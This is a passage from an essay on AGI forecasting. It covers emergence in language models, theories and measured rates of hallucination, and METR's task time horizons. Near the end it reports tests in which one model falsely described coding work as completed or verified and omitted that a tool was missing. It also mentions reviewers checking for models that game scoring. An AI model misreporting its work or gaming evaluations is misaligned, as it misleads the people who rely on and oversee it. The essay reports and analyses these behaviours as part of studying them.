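Since 2023 several groups have built the kind of forecast Wei asked for, which estimates a larger model's loss and then converts it into a test score. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) still describes forecasts of test scores as substantially noisier and less reliable than forecasts of loss. Some groups have made better forecasts by selecting tasks with predictable scores, but this helps only if the task of interest is one of them. Training after pre-training is another source of error because it can change scores considerably without any change in pre-training compute.

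### Sudden changes during training

Another way to test emergence is to look inside a network while it trains. Language models contain components called attention heads, which draw on earlier tokens when the network predicts the next one. Some become induction heads, which complete repeated patterns. Given the sequence A B C A B, an induction head finds the earlier A B and raises the probability of C.

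According to Barez and colleagues, Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that induction heads form during a short period of training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in the models they studied. They measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th, to see how much the extra context helped. This measure improved sharply during the same period, while the overall loss showed only a small bump.

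Two things can happen together without being connected, so Olsson and colleagues changed the network's design to make induction easier. Single-layer models, which normally never develop this kind of in-context learning, then developed it, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. This is much better evidence than a jump on a benchmark, because it links a change in behavior to a mechanism the researchers could manipulate. If Lu and colleagues are right about how many abilities depend on in-context learning, how it arises also matters more than how any single ability on Wei's list does.

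Grokking, in which a network begins to solve new problems long after it has mastered its training problems, shows that a sudden change in behavior can have a gradual cause. Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small network that had learned a form of arithmetic and found that its method relied on trigonometric identities. In copies saved earlier in training, they could see that this method had been developing steadily throughout the long period when the network failed on new problems. Scores on new problems jumped when the method was complete and the network lost the answers it had memorized.

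The same can be true of induction heads. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many heads gradually became induction heads, but their combined effect on behavior was still sharp. A developer who could measure such components might therefore get advance warning of a new ability. In nearly all the demonstrations so far, however, researchers started from a finished network and already knew what to look for. It is also unclear how far grokking carries over to language models, since researchers usually study it in networks that train many times on a small set of problems.

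Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a sudden change in a much simpler setting. They trained a model of 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, using five different seeds, and examined samples of its writing. The loss fell smoothly throughout each run, but the average length of correctly spelled words rose quickly from about 1.5 letters to 2.5 at around the same stage every time. The number of different misspellings peaked and then fell sharply, and fragments such as "y" and "yo" gave way to "you".

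Hong and Hong say these measures are continuous and avoid the metric problem. But the measures count a word as correct only if every letter is right, which is exact match on a small scale. A model that gets steadily better at single letters would produce correct words fairly suddenly, for the reason Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo gave. The experiment does show that the text a reader sees from a tiny model can change abruptly with no sign of it in the loss.

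A jump during training is also different from a jump between model sizes. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters suddenly learns a skill after 400 billion tokens, one with 2 billion after 300 billion tokens, and one with 4 billion after 200 billion. If a developer trains all three on 500 billion tokens, they all learn the skill, and a graph of final scores against model size is flat. If training stops at 250 billion tokens, only the largest has learned it, and the graph shows a jump, even though learning is equally abrupt in both cases.

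Sudden changes between smaller and larger models are easy to confuse with sudden changes during a single model's training, because larger models and longer training both use more compute. A graph with compute on its horizontal axis could show either. Someone forecasting AGI needs to know what the next generation of models will be able to do at the end of training. A sudden change partway through training matters more to a developer who tests a model only occasionally and may miss when it becomes dangerous.

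### Reasoning models and tiny networks in 2026

More recent experiments have studied models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how large a problem such models can solve. The typical limit rose from a size of about 20 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to several hundred for one with 70 billion. It followed a fairly regular curve, less than doubling each time the parameter count doubled. The same was true of three other tasks, including one on matching brackets.

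A researcher who gave these models only addition problems of size 100 would have seen the small models fail and the large ones succeed, and might have reported an emergent ability. A test of fixed difficulty can make steady growth look like a threshold, even if the metric is fair. Varying the difficulty is a good alternative to partial credit, because every answer still has to be completely right.

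One of the best-known examples of emergence from 2022 was that writing out intermediate steps helped only the larger versions of LaMDA. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) tested networks so small that one computer could train thousands of them in a day. These networks also did better when their training examples included the steps. The benefit came from the content of the steps, since adding meaningless tokens did not have the same effect. Working in steps therefore does not require a large network. But the tiny networks did not carry the skill over from one kind of task to another, and that transfer may require scale.

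*Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) reported results consistent with a sharp transition on questions that require combining several facts, but covered too narrow a range of model sizes to show whether one occurred. Its largest model had less than half as many parameters as GPT-3. A proper test of emergence needs a series of similar models with known sizes and training compute, and OpenAI did not disclose even the size of GPT-4. The evidence on sudden emergence is therefore weakest for the models that have most affected people's expectations of AGI.

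### A stricter definition from complexity science

Krakauer and colleagues, including Melanie Mitchell, a critic of GPT-4, think that most of this debate misuses the word "emergence". In complexity science, a system has an emergent property when a new, simpler description is enough to predict its behavior. For example, an engineer can describe flowing water by its pressure and mass without following each molecule. Emergence in this sense doesn't require a sudden change. They argue that this was the point of Anderson's "More Is Different", and that writing about language models has mostly lost it.

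They would want evidence that a language model's network has reorganized itself around a compact set of internal concepts, and that these concepts explain its success. Test scores alone cannot provide this. They compare a jump in scores to a program that does nothing useful until somebody writes the last loop. Its performance improves suddenly, but nobody would call the result emergent. They are also wary of comparisons with freezing water, where temperature alone controls the change. The "scale" of a language model combines billions of parameters with an enormous amount of human writing, which may already contain much of what the model seems to discover.

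Krakauer and colleagues' most interesting candidate for emergence is a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It had seen only lists of moves, yet researchers found a representation of the board inside it. This would be a compact internal description, and it did not depend on scale. But a later study concluded that the network relied on many separate rules of thumb. Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence for emergence in language models provocative but incomplete.

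Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator is very capable at arithmetic, but it cannot use an idea from one problem to solve a different one. In their view, intelligence means doing more with less, as when a physicist applies the same law to gravity and to electric charge. Language models instead need more resources to do more, and they see little reason to expect intelligence from systems that developers train to do well on one benchmark after another.

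This standard is useful for deciding what to call a discovery about a network, but much less useful for forecasting. A company that wants work done will not care whether a model does it with a few compact concepts or many rules of thumb, and OpenAI's definition of AGI doesn't distinguish between the two either. Efficiency could still matter indirectly, if systems without compact concepts turn out to fail on unfamiliar problems or to cost too much to improve.

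The philosopher Vladimír Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, starts from a similar point but reaches the opposite conclusion, that the abilities of neural networks are truly emergent. He argues that they belong to the network as a whole and that nobody can derive them from the simple behavior of its neurons, so he thinks the disputes about metrics, loss and in-context learning miss what matters. As evidence that networks are complex systems like the weather, he cites an experiment in which changing one parameter by a ten-billionth at the start of training had as much effect as starting again with new random numbers.

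That sensitivity makes it hopeless to predict the details of a trained network, but some of its properties remain predictable. The 80 copies of Qwen2.5 started from different random numbers, yet their ordinary training losses still formed a single smooth peak. Havlík also uses the word "emergent" so broadly that it covers a network's ability to recognize cats. An ability can be emergent in this sense and still improve at a steady rate, so the label does not help predict when the next emergent ability will arrive.

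### The senses of "emergent"

Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also found sharp changes in continuous measures and inside networks. The strength of the case for emergence depends on which of the following senses of the word a speaker means.

| Sense of "emergent" | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or missing |
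|---|---|---|
| Smaller models lack the ability and larger ones have it | GPT-3's arithmetic and many BIG-bench tasks | Few people dispute it, but the size required changes with training data and method |
| The ability appears suddenly as models grow | Zhao and colleagues found jumps between single runs, even with continuous measures | Exact match and tests of fixed difficulty can create jumps, and the chance that a run succeeds can rise gradually |
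| Nobody could have predicted it from smaller models | Some scores fall before they rise, and multiple-choice scores depend on erratic wrong options | Snell and colleagues predicted some cases up to four times the compute ahead, and OpenAI predicted many of GPT-4's coding results |
| The ability is absent until loss falls below a threshold | Du and colleagues found the same threshold on four tests | The tests form two similar pairs, and more practice on a task might move the threshold |
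| The ability appears suddenly during training | Induction heads and grokking | The underlying mechanism often develops gradually, and a jump in time need not mean a jump between sizes |
| Nobody trained the model to have the ability | GPT-3 learned to add by predicting text | Training text may include practice on similar tasks, and in-context learning may account for many cases |
| The network has formed a new and simpler internal description | The board inside the Othello network | Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence incomplete, and the Othello network may rely on many separate rules |

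## 2023 to 2026: why language models hallucinate and how much they still do

Hallucination is a reason to expect AGI later only if it is built into language models, rather than an error rate that developers can keep reducing. Yann LeCun's 2023 formula implies that it is built in. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, an n-token answer stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which falls as the answer gets longer.

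### Whether errors must compound

Under the formula, longer answers require much lower error rates. To get half of its 100-token answers right, a model needs an error rate of at most 0.7% per token. For answers of 1,000 tokens the limit is 0.07%, and for 50,000 tokens it is 0.0014%, or about one error in 72,000 tokens. At any fixed error rate above zero, the chance of a fully correct answer approaches zero as the answer gets longer.

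Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute the two assumptions behind this result, that errors are independent and that they are permanent. If 1% of tokens are wrong and errors are independent, 37% of 100-token answers contain no error. If the same number of errors come in bursts of ten, because a model that goes wrong stays wrong for a while, a burst begins at only about one token in a thousand, and 90% of such answers contain no error.

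Errors seem to cluster. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) gives an example from multiplication. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a mistake earlier in the answer should not affect it. Yet models were more likely to get the last digit right when the researchers supplied correct earlier digits. One explanation is that a model continues the kind of text it is given, and text with wrong digits resembles other text that contains mistakes. When errors cluster, wrong answers are worse, but more answers are entirely right.

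The second assumption is that errors are permanent. A model cannot delete what it has written, but it can correct a mistake later in its answer, as people do when they speak. If a model with an error rate of 1% per token corrects nine errors in ten, its effective rate is 0.1%, and the share of 500-token answers that are correct rises from under 1% to 61%. The assumption still has defenders. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) holds that a model cannot itself roll back an early error, and *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) points out that every token after a mistake depends on text that contains it.

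Arbuzov and colleagues propose a different formula:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Here k is the number of key tokens, such as a date or a step in an argument, and e_key is their error rate. The remaining tokens follow from grammar and context, so their error rate, e_non, is close to zero. The group cites a measurement that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend heavily on distant context. If only those tokens can be wrong, each with a 1% chance, a 1,000-token answer has a 40% chance of being correct, while LeCun's formula gives 0.004%.

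That is a large improvement, but if the share of key tokens stays at 9%, reliability still decays exponentially, though eleven times more slowly. Reliability can avoid exponential decay only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues think this is the case, but they concede that nobody has measured the quantities in their formula together on one benchmark.

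Results on long problems are better evidence than either formula. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. If a solution takes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, a model that could never correct a mistake would need an error rate of about one in two million tokens to score that well. The model is much more likely to be making mistakes and correcting them. LeCun's formula describes a model that writes straight through without checking, which is roughly how chatbots worked in early 2023.

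### Facts that appear only once

Compounding cannot explain the simplest hallucinations, which are only a few tokens long. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn. Taking a majority vote over many attempts helps with reasoning, because different attempts make different mistakes, but it helps little when the model never learned the fact.

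Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already offered an explanation for such errors in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They consider arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. The Good–Turing estimate, a classic result in statistics, uses the share of items seen exactly once to estimate how often the next item will be new. If the training text contains 1,000 posts about lunches, and 500 of them report a lunch that no other post mentions, then about half of all future lunch posts will report a lunch that is missing from the training text.

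A calibrated model assigns about half of its probability to these unseen lunches, because that is how often they occur. But nothing in the training text distinguishes the ones that happened from the enormous number that did not, so nearly all of that half goes to false statements. As a result, about half of what the model writes about lunches is false.

The theorem makes this precise. With a probability of at least 99%,

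hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n

where M is the share of facts that appear exactly once in training, F is the number of true facts of this kind, H is the number of possible false ones, and n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are usually tiny, because false statements vastly outnumber true ones and training sets are huge. The theorem also needs unseen facts to be about equally likely to be true. It holds for any design of network, and even if the training text contains no errors.

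The title overstates the result, and Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. Calibration is a property of models that have only been through pre-training. Later training can make a model less calibrated and more truthful, as seems to have happened with GPT-4. The theorem also doesn't cover facts that appear many times in the training data, or facts that follow from rules, such as which of two numbers is larger. Titles of books and articles usually appear many times, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them, and the same is probably true of reported court decisions like the ones ChatGPT made up in *Mata v. Avianca*. Futurism reported that a user found ChatGPT putting Poland's gross domestic product at more than two trillion dollars, about twice the real figure, which appears all over the web. Many of the best-known hallucinations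 therefore need another explanation.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that the framework, oddly, has no notion of truth apart from the text. A statement counts as a fact if it could occur in the documents the training text is drawn from. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates whenever it produces something that is not in Wikipedia, even a correct new proof. This simplification is sensible for studying facts such as birthdays, but poor for deciding whether a machine can discover anything.

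### Generating is harder than judging

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends the result to models that respond to prompts and can say "I don't know". Its main idea is that writing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones.

Kalai and colleagues imagine a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid statements drawn from the training text, and half are plausible errors drawn at random. Any language model can take this test if one counts a statement as accepted whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

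error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where the error rate is the share of the model's own output that is false, |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration. Pre-training tends to make δ small, since any model that could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities would do so as training continued.

The factor of two arises because half the test items are errors. Suppose the model accepts 30% of the errors. It gives each of these a probability above the cutoff of 1/|E|, so together they make up at least 30% of what it writes, but they add only 15 percentage points to its misclassification rate. Suppose it also rejects valid statements that make up 10% of the training text, which adds another 5 points. A calibrated model must still place about 10% of its probability on statements below the cutoff. There are too few valid statements to take up much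 of that probability, so nearly all of it goes to errors. The model therefore misclassifies 20% of the test items, and about 40% of its output is false.

For birthdays, the best a model can do on the test is to recognize the ones it has seen. Suppose the training text gives ten birthdays, eight of which are Einstein's, while two belong to people it mentions once. The share of examples that appear once, or singleton rate, is then 20%. For a large collection with the same rate, the theorem gives

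error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and 364 is the number of wrong birthdays a person can have. With 100 million examples and a perfectly calibrated model, the bound is 18%. With a million it is under 8%, because the correction for chance is much larger. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm that comes close to the bound, so nobody could prove a much higher one for models of this type.

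Other errors on the Is-It-Valid test come from a poor model rather than missing information. Asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in each of ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered "1". Such errors should become less common as models improve, but better reasoning can't supply missing information, such as a stranger's birthday.

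### Tests that reward guessing

Pre-trained language models rarely output "I don't know" when they lack a fact, such as a person's birthday, because such statements are rare in the text they imitate. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers grade models keeps them guessing even after later training that is supposed to stop it.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine mark each answer right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know", and the tenth gives it partial credit at most. A model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, but no chance if it answers "I don't know". If two models have the same knowledge, the one that always guesses will rank higher, so developers who want to top the rankings have a reason to prefer it.

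"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns none. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. If a model is 60% sure, answering has an expected score of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. If it is 80% sure, the expected score is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. Some school examinations, including older versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties.

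Kalai and colleagues want these penalties in the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test has little influence when dozens of others reward guessing. At least one test has since moved in that direction. The current version of a benchmark of legal work, described in the list of evaluations in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

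The argument about grading is less secure than the theorems. Guessing is the best strategy on a right-or-wrong test, and Kalai and colleagues call their proof of this trivial. But they did not compare a model trained with penalties for wrong answers to one trained without them, so they did not measure how much hallucination the grading causes. Human raters may matter as much, since ChatGPT's trainers had favored long answers though no benchmark required it.

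### Whether saying "I don't know" would be a cure

A language model could, in principle, avoid hallucinating altogether by declining to answer some questions. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that has a list of known answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, though it is nearly useless. The example shows that hallucination is not mathematically inevitable for every language system, but not how many questions a model would have to decline to avoid it.

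Some theorists have proved that any computable model must give false answers to infinitely many possible questions. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki accepts this but argues that such questions can be so rare that nobody would notice, and that this kind of inevitability cannot explain the errors people actually encounter.

A confidence threshold also limits the error rate for each claim, not for a whole document. Suppose a model writes a biography with 30 facts and includes only those it is 95% sure of. If its confidence is accurate and the errors are independent, only 21% of its biographies will be free of mistakes. This is LeCun's formula applied to claims instead of tokens, and it is much harder to dismiss here because a model cannot correct an error it has no reason to suspect. Looking things up helps, but a model that does not find the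 answer must still either guess or admit failure.

The largest difficulty is that a model has to recognize what it does not know. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They found internal signals, active by default, that lead the model to decline a question. When a question mentioned a familiar name, other signals suppressed these and the model answered. It said basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers switched on the signals for a known name, the model said that Batkin played chess.

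The mechanism can also fail when researchers do not intervene. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he had not written. Recognition of his name had suppressed the refusal, although the model had not learned the answer. The study traced only part of what happens inside one model, but the intervention with Batkin makes it fairly good evidence of cause. It suggests that at least some hallucinations come from a faulty check, which developers can improve, and that such errors should be most common on subjects a model has only partly learned.

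### Measured rates

Published hallucination rates are hard to compare because they are fractions of different totals. A model answers some questions correctly, answers some incorrectly and declines the rest. When OpenAI announced *Why Language Models Hallucinate* in September 2025, it reported all three figures for two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the first three.

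| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |
| Right minus wrong | −51 | −4 |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 99% | 33% |

The older o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini, but it gave wrong answers almost three times as often because it nearly always guessed when it lacked the answer. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half of the questions. Earlier that year, o4-mini had alarmed people with a hallucination rate of 48% on PersonQA, OpenAI's internal test of facts about people. This was three times the rate of the previous model, o1, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more*.

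The most useful independent comparison is AA-Omniscience, a benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It asks difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer does not change it. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero when the test began in November 2025. By the time GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's newest model, the best score was 33, according to the company. It later recorded a score of 44 for GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 67. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores, so an easier test does not explain the rise.

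Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right, and its net score of 67 means it gets about 12% wrong and leaves about 9% unanswered or only partly answered. When it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half of the time. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, got 67% right and had a net score of 43, so about 24% of its answers were wrong. If Fable 5.2 had answered wrongly as often as Fable 5.1 on the questions it didn't get right, its additional right answers would still have cut wrong answers to about 15%. About three quarters of the drop in wrong answers therefore came from more right answers and the rest from less guessing, though this estimate is rough because the question set changed.

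Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, are much more cautious. Artificial Analysis reports that they give a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions they don't get right, so they are wrong on less than 4% of all questions. Their net scores are still lower than Fable 5.2's because they know less or decline more, and no model yet combines Fable 5.2's knowledge with their caution.

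OpenAI has published lower error rates from its own tests, but they are hard to check. When it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that day it changed the figures in the announcement to 2% and 9.4%, then restored the original ones. Forlini quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complained that OpenAI had not even disclosed the number of questions. Both sets of figures show a large improvement over the earlier model, but the changes are a good reason not to rely much on the difference between 2% and 4%.

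OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes another test, using conversations in which users had reported a factual error. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the reported error. These conversations are unusually difficult, and OpenAI warns against reading the results as error rates in ordinary use. The test may also somewhat favor any new model, because it consists of cases where older models had failed.

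Progress has not been steady at Anthropic either. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. In tests of Opus 5, Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, was far more cautious. On a hard multilingual test, it answered "Unsure" 55.2% of the time and was wrong 12.1% of the time, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's results. It answered the remaining third or so correctly. Fable 5.2 has nearly the same error rate on AA-Omniscience but gets 79% right. Although the tests differ, the comparison shows how little can be learned about a model from its error rate alone.

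Hallucination rates are very different on easy questions. Monperrus (2026), a computer scientist based in Sweden, tested 29 models on his own biography, and several, including the GPT-5 family, made no false statements. Some of these successful models were quite old, so his questions were probably easy. AI has no single hallucination rate because the rate depends on the questions, and a company can publish a high or low rate by choosing them.

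### The 2023 predictions of a cure

In June 2023 Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist in New Delhi, asked Sam Altman about hallucinated recipes. Altman replied that he thought OpenAI would get the problem "to a much, much better place" in a year and a half or two years, and that by then "we won't still talk about these", though he did not promise that models would stop hallucinating. The exchange appeared in an Associated Press story about experts who doubted that the problem could be solved (O'Brien, 2023).

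His deadline fell between December 2024 and June 2025. The first part of the forecast is too vague to be proved wrong, and it is hard to say that it had come true by then, with o4-mini released in April 2025. The second part was plainly wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which OpenAI researchers published in September 2025, says that hallucinations "continue to plague the field". After GPT-5 came out, the OpenAI executive Nick Turley advised people to treat ChatGPT as a second opinion. New Kerala's *Use ChatGPT as second opinion, not primary source* reports that GPT-5 was still wrong about 10% of the time and that OpenAI expected no complete solution soon.

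Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the start-up Inflection AI, made a bolder forecast the same month, writing that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Crovitz, in *AI gets accurate*, recounts that Gary Marcus offered to bet $25,000 against this, and then complained that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" as a model that is still wrong 20% of the time. GPT-5's 10% would count as success by that definition, though its smaller version's 26% on SimpleQA would not. The forecast failed in the ordinary sense of the words, because in November 2025 the best models still gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones on AA-Omniscience.

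Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (2024) reported another optimistic forecast in April, from a former Google AI researcher. A year later, o4-mini was inventing facts about people in nearly half of its answers on PersonQA. These optimists were right about the direction but too early by at least a year or two, a modest error by the standards of AI forecasting.

Some skeptics made claims that are harder to assess. "This isn't fixable," Emily Bender told the Associated Press in 2023. Models still hallucinate, so strictly speaking, nothing has refuted her. But she also held that language models are right only by chance, which is hard to reconcile with a model that answers 79% of a set of hard questions correctly and declines some that it cannot answer. Her prediction that the remaining errors would be in obscure matters, where readers are less likely to notice them,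 has held up better. Kalai and Vempala's theory also predicts errors there.

### What the rates imply for AGI

None of the theory shows that language models cannot reach general intelligence. The argument that errors compound fails once a model can correct itself, and the theorems about rare facts describe a limit that also applies to people, who cannot work out a stranger's birthday. Well-educated adults differ from a guessing model mainly in admitting when they don't know, and the results for Gemini 4 suggest that developers can train models to admit this too, though the models then answer fewer questions.

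Hallucination rates matter more for definitions of AGI based on the work a system can do. If a report contains 50 factual claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being true, the chance that all 50 are true is only 36%, so somebody has to check it. Such a system can save an employee a lot of time and still be unable to replace them. Hallucination is therefore an obstacle to meeting OpenAI's definition, which requires highly autonomous systems. The size of the obstacle depends on how much harm mistakes do and whether another program can catch them. Computer code and proofs are often easy to check, but legal arguments and medical advice usually aren't.

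For an agent that works alone, false statements about its own work may be a greater problem than wrong facts. In OpenAI's tests on coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonest reports, GPT-5.6 Sol's reports misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra's, for example by describing something as completed or verified when it was not. When a search tool was missing, Sol's reports failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra's. An employer who cannot trust such reports has to inspect the work, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it.

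Falling error rates weaken one argument that AGI is far off. Marcus listed hallucination first among his reasons for doubting that AGI was near, and a forecaster who gave that reason heavy weight in 2023 should give it less in 2026. But a low hallucination rate is not by itself evidence of general intelligence. Artificial Analysis reported that before Gemini 4, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on AA-Omniscience, 1%. That model has about a billion parameters, fewer than the largest GPT-2 of 2019. A model can reach such a rate by declining to answer nearly every question it would get wrong.

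## 2024 to 2026: forecasts based on measured trends

By 2025, people who argued that artificial general intelligence was near had a new kind of evidence in graphs of steady progress, which anyone could extend into the future. The best known comes from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) begins with the observation that models did very well on exams but could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant. Models seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than performing any single one, so METR decided to measure the length of the tasks they can complete.

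### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, contractors with about five years of experience attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person finishes in one hour and another in four, it counts as a two-hour task. The contractors start with no background on the task, so a two-hour task is one a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

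A model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it gamed the scoring. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes 80%. If b is two thirds, the 80% horizon is one eighth of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of two hours. Real models in early 2026 were not far from that ratio. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and in April the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours.

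Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so neither figure is how long a model can work on its own.

The results also bear on Yann LeCun's argument that errors compound. If a model failed through random slips at a constant rate per minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, and it would have a similar chance of success on every task of the same length. But METR found that GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, failed every time on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Most of its failures depended on the task, and random slips seem to have mattered less.

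An employer may want a success rate well above 80%. On the curve above, the model with the 16-hour horizon would have a 99% horizon of about one minute, but this is only an illustration, because nobody has measured a 99% horizon. METR (2026) estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length. Even then, if 2% of the tasks were faulty, no model could score above 98% and every 99% horizon would come out as zero. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the others, but for now the graphs are least informative about high reliability, which is what the old worry about false answers concerns.

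### How quickly the horizon has grown

In METR's first results, the 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated that the doubling time fell from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135 days in 2025. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) found a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole period and 131 days since 2023.

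Ajeya Cotra, who in 2022 had moved her date for transformative AI to 2040 and now works at METR, underestimated the trend even though she was following it closely. In January 2026 she forecast that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, more than double the previous record. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cautions against taking that estimate literally, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had too few tasks that the best models failed. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

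In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the graph with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows roughly tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original rate.

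ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the trend to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A plausible systematic error could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation he tried. The doubling time matters more for forecasting because, if it is 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 changes the date at which a model reaches any given horizon by only about four months. He could not test for the possible bias that stronger people might have attempted the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time as well.

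Equal steps on the graph may also not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in the years when models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range may have been easy to achieve, but models have since gone well beyond it, and growth has shown no sign of slowing.

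The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and a capability for each model, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but those measures were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies train models heavily on such tasks because a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

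### Extending a line or expecting a jump

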